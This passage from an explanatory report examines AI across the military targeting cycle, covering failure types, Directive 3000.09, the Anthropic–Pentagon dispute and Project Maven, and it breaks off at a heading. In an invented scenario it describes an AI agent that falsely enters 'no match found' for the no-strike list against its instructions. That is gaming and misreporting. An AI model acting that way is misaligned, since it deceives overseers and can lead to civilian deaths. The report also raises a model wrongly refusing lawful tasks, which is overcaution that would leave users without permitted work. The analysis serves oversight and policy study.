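# AI alignment risks at each stage of the military targeting cycle

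## The targeting cycle and the ways AI can fail in it

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will act against, matching a weapon or other means to each target, and judging the result. Soldiers call the full sequence, from noticing a possible target to judging the effect of a strike on it, the targeting cycle or the kill chain. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage. Some of these uses go back at least to the 1980s, when the US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Newer software has taken over much of the sorting and recommending that staff officers used to do by hand.

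AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In targeting, that intention comes partly from the commander's orders and partly from the law of war, and a system can depart from either. Wrong strikes happened long before today's AI. Baker (2026) recalls in *Kill Chain* that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It is therefore fair to compare AI with a process that already went wrong at times, and useful to ask which errors AI adds and which it makes harder to see.

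### The slow cycle and the fast one

US doctrine describes two processes, one nested inside the other. The outer one is the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because it binds the army, navy, air force and other services together). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, which may overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and targeting guidance.
2. Staff study the adversary's systems, develop possible targets and put them in order of priority.
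3. Staff work out which capabilities could produce the desired effect on each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess what the strikes achieved.

The inner process belongs to phase 5. Its name, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", lists its steps:

- Find: sensors detect something that might be a target. Staff pursue it, hand it to the slower process, keep watching, or discard it, and in some cases they enter it on the no-strike list.
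- Fix: staff focus sensors on the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
- Track: sensors follow it. If they lose it, staff usually have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.
- Target: staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to bystanders and choose a weapon. Someone with the authority to do so approves the strike.
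- Engage: the order goes out and the unit strikes.
- Assess: staff make a first estimate of the damage. A confirmed miss may lead to a second strike at once.

Deliberate targeting covers known targets that staff plan for in advance, either to strike at a set time or to hold "on call" until they turn up. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, which nobody selected in the current cycle. Some of these are already on file and become reachable, and others are new. The distinction depends on timing, so the same missile launcher can be a planned target on Monday and a target of opportunity on Thursday.

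The timing greatly affects the risk of error, though. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours of lead time, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, while dynamic targeting usually works within the current 24-hour period and sometimes much faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of intelligence to both, but concede that staff may know less about a dynamic target before a strike. They also say that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete every step from find to engage by itself, with much less coordination and approval. Many people therefore have a chance to catch a mistaken identification in the slower process, but possibly only one person does in the faster one.

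### Where AI comes in

AI's part in targeting falls into six stages, which do not line up perfectly with the official steps.

| Stage | Fast sequence | Joint targeting cycle | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Find | Phases 2 and 5 | Image-recognition models pick out vehicles, people and changes on the ground in satellite and drone footage. |
| Data fusion | Fix and track | Phases 2 and 5 | Software links reports from cameras, radar, phones and text to one object or person and keeps that picture current. |
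| Target nomination | Between find and target | Phase 2, or phase 5 for targets of opportunity | Models score or rank people, objects and places as candidates for the strike list. |
| Decision support | Target | Phases 3 and 4, or phase 5 for targets of opportunity | Software proposes weapons, units and timings, and language models summarise the evidence for the person who decides. |
| Weapon guidance | Engage | Phase 5 | Software on board a weapon steers it and may recognise the target in the last part of the flight. |
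| Damage assessment | Assess | Phase 6, with a first look in phase 5 | Models interpret images taken after a strike to estimate what it hit and how badly. |

Real products can span more than one of these stages. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought machine learning into US targeting, covers both sensing and fusion. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes algorithms and platforms that combine feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text to detect threats and track targets. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) divides the fast sequence more finely, into 28 functions, to match a particular AI method to each. It lists the detection of battle damage under "find", which makes sense because the process is a loop, and a report that a building still stands is also a reason to strike it again.

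Considering each stage separately is useful because the AI systems involved can differ. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that "military AI" covers so many kinds of system that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For example, a face-matching tool and a language model that drafts briefings fail in different ways, and different people are in a position to notice those failures.

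The table has no row for Phase 1, in which the commander writes down the purpose of the operation. Everything later is judged a success or a failure against that text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want measures and indicators at this point, to show whether a strike had its effect. Anyone who builds AI for the later stages needs something measurable too, and a measure is easier to give to a machine than a purpose.

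### Five failures in one invented strike

Suppose a brigade is hunting for truck-mounted rocket launchers. A drone films a flatbed truck beside a packing shed on a farm. The truck is carrying a dozen irrigation pipes, and the driver is a farmer. The brigade could end up striking the truck for several different reasons.

A reliability failure occurs when a system has the right task but performs it wrongly. Here the image model is supposed to tell launchers from other trucks, but it labels the pipes as launch tubes. Even a good model will sometimes make this mistake, and when real targets are rare, a low error rate can still mean that most alerts are false. Suppose the drones film 5,000 ordinary trucks and ten real launchers in a week. A model that finds every launcher and wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a hundred will produce 60 alerts, 50 of them false.

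Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which people use it. Suppose the developers trained and tested the image model on summer footage of a desert, and the farm lies under snow. The rate of false alerts might climb from one truck in a hundred to one in ten, which would mean 500 false alerts a week instead of 50. The result is still a reliability failure, but its cause deserves a separate name because the developers' test results would not reveal it. Testing for it in advance is hard in war. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), formal methods and simulations can only partly assess these systems, and in practice the battlefield has become the testing ground.

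A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Suppose the image model identifies the pipes correctly, but a second program ranks vehicles by how closely their drivers' behavior resembles that of past launcher crews, who drove at night, parked under cover and phoned soldiers. The farmer drives to market before dawn, parks in the shed and phones a brother who is a conscript. His truck gets a high score, which is correct in that every input is true and the program has done exactly what its builders specified. But resembling a launcher crew does not make a farmer a lawful target. This is an alignment failure, meaning that the system pursues or reports something other than what its users intend, even though it works as built.

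Overtrust, or automation bias, means that people accept a machine's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. The analyst on shift would see pipes after ten seconds with the footage, but the screen shows a red box labeled "launcher" and the truck is about to leave, so the analyst approves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* locates the main risk of military AI in how people use these systems and sometimes rely on them too much. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, means that people reject output they should have accepted, as would happen if the software warned that a family lived in the packing shed and the analyst dismissed the warning.

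The remaining case is a model that acts against its instructions. Suppose the brigade uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to assemble target files. Its instructions are to stop and alert an officer whenever it cannot reach the no-strike list. When the database goes down, the agent enters "no match found" and passes the file along, perhaps because its training rewarded finished files more often than halted ones. This is also an alignment failure, because the agent broke a clear instruction. It is hard for a reviewer to catch, since a file with a false entry looks just like a file with a true one. Describing this failure does not require a theory of what, if anything, the model wants.

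### Are these just engineering failures?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, would object to some of this vocabulary. She came to AI from safety engineering, where the standard questions are whether a system is reliable, accurate and fit for purpose, and whether it performs as intended. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she argued that AI companies have borrowed the word "safety" for other questions, such as whether a model is autonomous or has intentions. In her view, AI does only what people build it to do, and talk of systems that "go rogue" conveniently lets the builders say that the AI made the decision. She wants accountability to stay with those who design the systems and those who deploy them despite known error rates.

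Some evidence supports the worry about blame. After a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, much of the coverage, by Baker's account, focused on whether the language model Claude had chosen the target and whether it could be trusted. Few people debated Maven, the system used for the targeting, and the people who bought, configured and used it received little attention.

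Khlaaf's figures are less well supported than her point about blame. She put the baseline accuracy and reliability of such systems at 30 to 60 percent and compared their use to indiscriminate targeting, but she gave no source for the range in the interview. No single range could describe translation tools, image recognition and risk scores, and Wood and colleagues criticize this mistake of treating different systems as one.

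Khlaaf seems right about reliability failures and distribution shift, where the word "alignment" adds nothing to what engineers already say. The farmer's high score is a different kind of problem, because standard tests compare a system's output with its specification, and the ranking program would pass. Raising its accuracy would only make it better at finding people who resemble launcher crews. Khlaaf comes close to granting this when she says that people are not always precise in specifying an AI system's task. A safety engineer could reply that "fit for purpose" already covers the case, and perhaps it does in principle, but in practice someone has to ask the question that "alignment" refers to, which is what the system is accurate *at*.

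Military writers knew of this problem before machine learning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against "simply servicing a list of targets", which happens when staff treat the number of targets struck as if it were the commander's objective. Misreading a military term can lead to the same mistake. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of "destroy". In doctrine, a target is destroyed when it cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission, and Crifasi argues that a general-purpose language model will not interpret the word this way without training on military terms. A program that equates "destroyed" with "the roof has collapsed" might correctly detect a collapsed roof and report the target destroyed while a transmitter in the basement still works.

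The term "alignment failure" also need not excuse anyone. Someone chose resemblance as the measure, someone else accepted it, and a commander used the list. Calling the result an alignment failure can refer to those choices. The same is true of the agent with the false entry, whose behaviour came from training that people designed. The term shifts blame away from people only when a writer ends the explanation at the model.

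### How one error feeds the next

The failures described so far were considered separately, but Khlaaf argues more broadly that military AI consists of many flawed models chained together, which "build off of each other". Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute explore this idea in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive project published in July 2026. The project follows a fictional strike in detail to show how flaws in one model affect the next.

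An algorithm that scans satellite images flags twelve unusual sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military tracks every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message in a regional dialect, and a language model's translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo, whom a risk-scoring system rates at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing someone as an enemy fighter. The score draws on social media posts, friends and phone contacts in the opposing army, and camera sightings near a base. Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating. A drone then films four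 people loading boxes, and its software classes them as men of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst recommends a strike.

The translation does the most damage here. The doubtful phrase makes Christo look dangerous and creates the deadline that prevents anyone from checking it. All later evidence then reaches the analyst as confirmation, although boxes on a truck would have meant little without the message. Khlaaf cites a similar real case from an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. A system confused a word like "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, but someone caught the error in time.

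If a chain of five models works only when every model is right, and each is right 95 times in 100 with independent errors, the whole chain is right about 77 times in 100 (0.95⁵). A later step can also reduce errors by checking an earlier one. Two sensors that each wrongly flag one ordinary truck in ten will both flag the same truck only once in a hundred, provided their errors are independent. If the second sensor errs whenever the first one does, the figure stays at one in ten, and the second check increases confidence without improving accuracy. Christo's case is close to this, because the drone goes where the earlier models pointed and the analyst interprets its pictures in light of their output.

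A fictional story can show that such a chain is possible, but not how often real chains amplify or catch errors, and the project gives no rate. Johnson and colleagues also accept the mechanism, even though they want more automation in the naval kill chain. They state that the chain's functions can introduce or increase uncertainty as well as inherit it.

### Four questions for any case

Public evidence about military AI is patchy and the systems differ greatly, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each case.

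- What does the system optimise or report? For the farmer's truck the answer was "resemblance to past launcher crews", and most of the trouble followed from it. The answer often differs from the name on the product.
- Who could notice an error? In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided, correctly, that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls him the sort of person people imagine when they ask for a "human in the loop". An analyst with three minutes and no knowledge of the dialect is in a poorer position. Noticing afterwards can be just as hard. A US military spokesperson told the investigators behind Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.
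- How many strikes does one error touch? A tired analyst misreads one screen, but a fault in shared software reaches everyone who relies on it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users. Each person now stands behind far more decisions, and many of those decisions rest on the same models.
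- Can anyone correct the error before it does harm? This depends mostly on time, and time is what militaries hope to save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the 72-hour air planning cycle as something AI could greatly shorten. Some of those hours are waste, and some are the hours in which a second officer might look at the truck again. Human Rights Watch takes the legal side of this: a force that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets and assessing civilian harm cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping the precautions that the law requires.

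## What Directive 3000.09 covers and leaves out

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the last public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. There is no ban on weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although news reports have often described the directive as one. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, said the directive only sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Those requirements are meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm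 to bystanders.

### Which systems it covers

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a system counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and ready to abort the attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's definition allows it to find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. An example is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.

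The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how precisely the operator has to choose the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. A weapon sent after the six tanks now crossing a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent after any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous.

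Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, a term defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, some simpler munitions and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion removes most of the AI in the targeting cycle. An image-recognition model inside a missile's seeker is covered because it is part of a weapon. If the same model runs on a headquarters server and labels footage from an unarmed drone, the directive appears not to cover it, even if its labels determine where the missile goes.

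### What it requires

The directive requires every covered weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the word is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The Congressional Research Service explains judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who switches on an automatic missile defence system for the night has exercised judgment over everything it shoots down during that time.

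The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is loosely worded for a good reason, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while the planners of a strike on a bridge have days. But the phrase rules out very little by itself, and it is hard to imagine an engineer rejecting a design because of it.

The testing requirements are more concrete. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI. Software changes after the first operational tests require further checks. The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings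 that call for new tests. This directly addresses distribution shift, since a munition moved from desert to snow should be retested.

How well this works depends on the staff available to do it. The Pentagon's operational testing office sets many of the standards. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

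Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time. If the algorithms, targets or intended environment later change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

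Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same restriction to equipment
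- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Provision | Stages it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and scope | Weapon guidance, plus any sensing, fusion or ranking done by software that is part of a weapon | Separate software at every other stage |
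| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapon guidance, and the commander's decision to use the weapon | The decision-support software that informs the commander |
| Testing and monitoring | Weapon guidance and on-board sensing | Separate software for recognition, fusion, nomination, planning and damage assessment |
| Senior review | Weapon guidance, in autonomous weapons without an exemption | Semi-autonomous weapons, many defensive systems and all separate software |

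### The claim that a human is always in the loop

In June 2026, however, a Defense Department official wrote in a statement to NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human action once activated, and the senior review exists so that officials can approve such systems. Supervised missile defences, which a person can stop but which can fire without a person's order, don't need that approval.

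The statement comes closer to describing US practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous weapons for offence, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't. Still, "always" is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of the Patriot air-defence system, which Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call "auto-fire" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most people would take "in the loop" to mean more than that a person switches the system on and answers for the result, but perhaps the official meant only that, because the same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command.

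### One munition and one program

To see how the directive works in practice, suppose the brigade that was hunting for rocket launchers wants a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The operator draws a box five kilometres wide on a map and enters "rocket launchers". The munition searches the box, compares what its sensors detect with stored images and dives on a match.

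Directive 3000.09 covers a guided munition that is sent to attack "rocket launchers" and selects its own targets. The munition counts as autonomous because "rocket launchers" is a class of target, not a specific group, so the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense. No exemption applies, because the munition is used to attack rather than defend and its force is lethal. An abort button would not change this, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The munition needs both senior reviews unless an earlier approval covers it or the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

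If the operator must mark one truck on the screen before the munition dives, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, although it still has to pass the required tests. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. Anduril says the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The exemption from senior review depends on how people *intend* to use a weapon, and the directive requires the Pentagon to document that intention before formal development and again before fielding. Two drones with nearly identical software could therefore go through different approval processes.

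Suppose a brigade uses a program that recommends targets. It runs on a server, goes through a week of drone footage, and produces a ranked list of 60 suspected launchers with coordinates. An officer approves or rejects each one. The program carries no warhead and fires nothing, so on the ordinary reading of Directive 3000.09 it is not a weapon system. On that reading, it needs no senior review, and the directive's testing and monitoring rules don't apply, so the directive doesn't require anyone to test the program again if the brigade moves from desert to snow.

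If the program flags the farmer's irrigation pipes and a hurried officer approves the strike, a semi-autonomous missile can destroy the truck in full compliance with the directive, because an operator selected the target and the missile hit it. The strike might not even count as an unintended engagement, since the officer meant to hit that truck and was wrong only about what it was.

The officer must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for testing of its AI capabilities in general. But these rules don't give the program the reviewers or detailed testing requirements that the munition gets. The directive might cover the program if the brigade connected it directly to the launchers, so that a high score triggered a strike without an officer's involvement, because the program and launcher together would then do what the definition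 of an autonomous weapon describes.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Three months after that deadline, no revised text appears to be public, and the 2023 version is the latest available. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it. The law described by the Congressional Research Service requires it to notify the defence committees of changes within 30 days but does not mention publication. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to field more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command for drones and autonomous systems to reach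 initial capability by October 2027.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires all the AI they adopt for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. These requirements cover targeting software as well as weapons. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which might set new rules for the brigade's program even if the Pentagon does not change the scope of Directive 3000.09.

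### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

The order to revise the directive started a debate about its scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the broadest proposal. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from individual drones to the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and directs many drones at once. It therefore proposes that any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it is in a munition or runs as software.

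The argument is strongest for swarms. Each drone in a swarm might attack only the target it was given, so a reviewer who looked at one drone at a time could miss that software, not a person, had chosen the targets. The proposal is less clear about the tools in use today, because it describes two very different rules. The new definition would not cover a program that recommends trucks as targets to an officer, since the program does not engage anything. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a translation tool.

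Just Security recommends smaller edits, starting with clearer wording for "specific target group". In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may attack them individually or whether the human choice lapsed when the formation broke up. Just Security also recommends that the Pentagon clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in the directive. Clearer wording would help with both problems, but it would not bring the brigade's program under the directive's tests.

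Blanchard and Bruun give a reason to treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Weapons therefore need limits on targets, time and area, along with a way to intervene, whereas users of decision support need to be able to challenge, correct or disregard its output. A geographical limit, for example, would not keep an analyst from trusting a bad score. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction can blur, because a system such as the Patriot can be either kind, depending on its mode. They leave open whether governments should add decision support to the existing international talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks or take no special approach.

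In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked six questions, mostly about friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemy manipulation of hastily fielded weapons (Gallego, 2026). In two of them he named decision-support systems, asking how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by their targeting recommendations and what staff would deal with civilian harm from them. Answers would be useful because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes.

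Extending the testing and monitoring rules to targeting software seems easier to defend than extending the senior review. The brigade's program can fail in the snow for the same reasons as the munition, and testers could detect the failures in much the same way. Senior review suits a weapon that changes every few years, but for frequently updated software it would probably cause long delays or become a formality. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would make some of these changes, according to Liang. It covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a register of failures and near misses. Its passage was uncertain at the time.

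### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on military use of Claude, its family of AI models. The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In January Hegseth told the department to require its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up two contractual prohibitions, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes as covering "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that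 Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic set the weapons limit because it believed AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The government replied that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department put it in a quote in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government also feared that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, this fear arose partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation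 abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version.

The Pentagon's fear is partly about alignment, since a model trained to refuse certain tasks might wrongly refuse a lawful one that resembles them. But Anthropic had declared its limits openly, and planners can work around limits they know about. Judge Karen Henderson made a related point in her dissent, distinguishing sabotage from a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions. NSPM-11 nonetheless adopts the government's position without naming a company. It requires agencies to ensure that no commercial supplier can block, disable or secretly change an AI system the military depends on.

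Courts have split over whether Hegseth could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk, because he did so under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

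Anthropic's terms left most of the targeting cycle open. The surveillance limit protected Americans and did not restrict the analysis of foreign targets. The weapons limit applied to the last step before a strike, though it is debatable whether it covered a drone that finishes an attack on a target an operator has chosen. The terms still allowed sensing, data fusion, target nomination, decision support and damage assessment as long as a person made the decision to strike, and the US military reportedly used Claude to help with targeting in the Iran war. Directive 3000.09 applies at almost the same point in the cycle. Both would let a model put the farmer's truck at the top of a list if an officer approved the strike.

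## Sensing and Project Maven's image recognition

Project Maven began in 2017 with image models that labelled drone footage. Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover this kind of separate software. US drones were filming more than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, gives the example of five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, podcast interview, 2026). *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that the drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East by 2019.

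### From video to boxes

An object detector is a program that finds things in an image and names them. Developers train it on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and added a label such as "truck" or "person". The program adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes and labels closely match the human ones. Preparing the pictures takes a lot of labour, and thousands of people labelled and sorted data for Maven in its early days.

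The software splits a video into still frames. For each frame, the detector produces a long list of candidate boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software deletes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one, since they probably mark the same object, and hides every remaining box that scores below a chosen threshold. A tracking program may link the boxes that are left from frame to frame, so a truck keeps the same box as it moves.

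The detector can only use the labels on its list, so if the list contains "vehicle" but not "ambulance", it can only label an ambulance as a vehicle. The confidence score is also easy to misread. A score of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten detections with that score are right, but this holds only if developers have checked the scores against known answers, and only for footage that resembles what they checked.

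The threshold determines which mistakes people see. Suppose again that a week of footage contains ten rocket launchers and 5,000 ordinary trucks. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |

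Recall is the share of real objects that a system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold for an alert usually increases precision but lowers recall, and the best setting depends on how the alerts will be used. Analysts who have an afternoon to check the alerts can tolerate 50 false ones, but a helicopter crew with seconds to decide cannot. A threshold that works well for finding possible targets may therefore be a bad one for deciding whether to fire.

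"Accuracy" is easier to misinterpret. At a threshold of 0.3, the model classifies 4,960 of the 5,010 trucks correctly, or 99 percent. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would classify about 5,000 correctly and score even higher.

### Maven from 2017 to 2024

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, conceived Project Maven and ran it until 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. That was enough to impress Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

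Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, and the Maven team met the deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later got some value out of it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

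Cukor knew that the software was not ready. According to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, he argued that using unreliable AI on the battlefield was the only way to improve it and to teach soldiers to use it. He had a point, since footage from the place of use is the best remedy for distribution shift, but the people being filmed are exposed to the software's errors until it improves. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. According to Manson's book, "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise*, 2026). Presumably this meant risks to the military, since a mistaken strike is as dangerous to civilians in Somalia as it is elsewhere.

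Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, which had supplied some of the algorithms, declined to renew its contract after employee protests, and Palantir built the display platform that became the Maven Smart System. Soldiers then began to connect detection to weapons. In a 2020 test at a US Army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, up to 267 in one day. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over Maven's image work in January 2023.

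### What the published recognition rates mean

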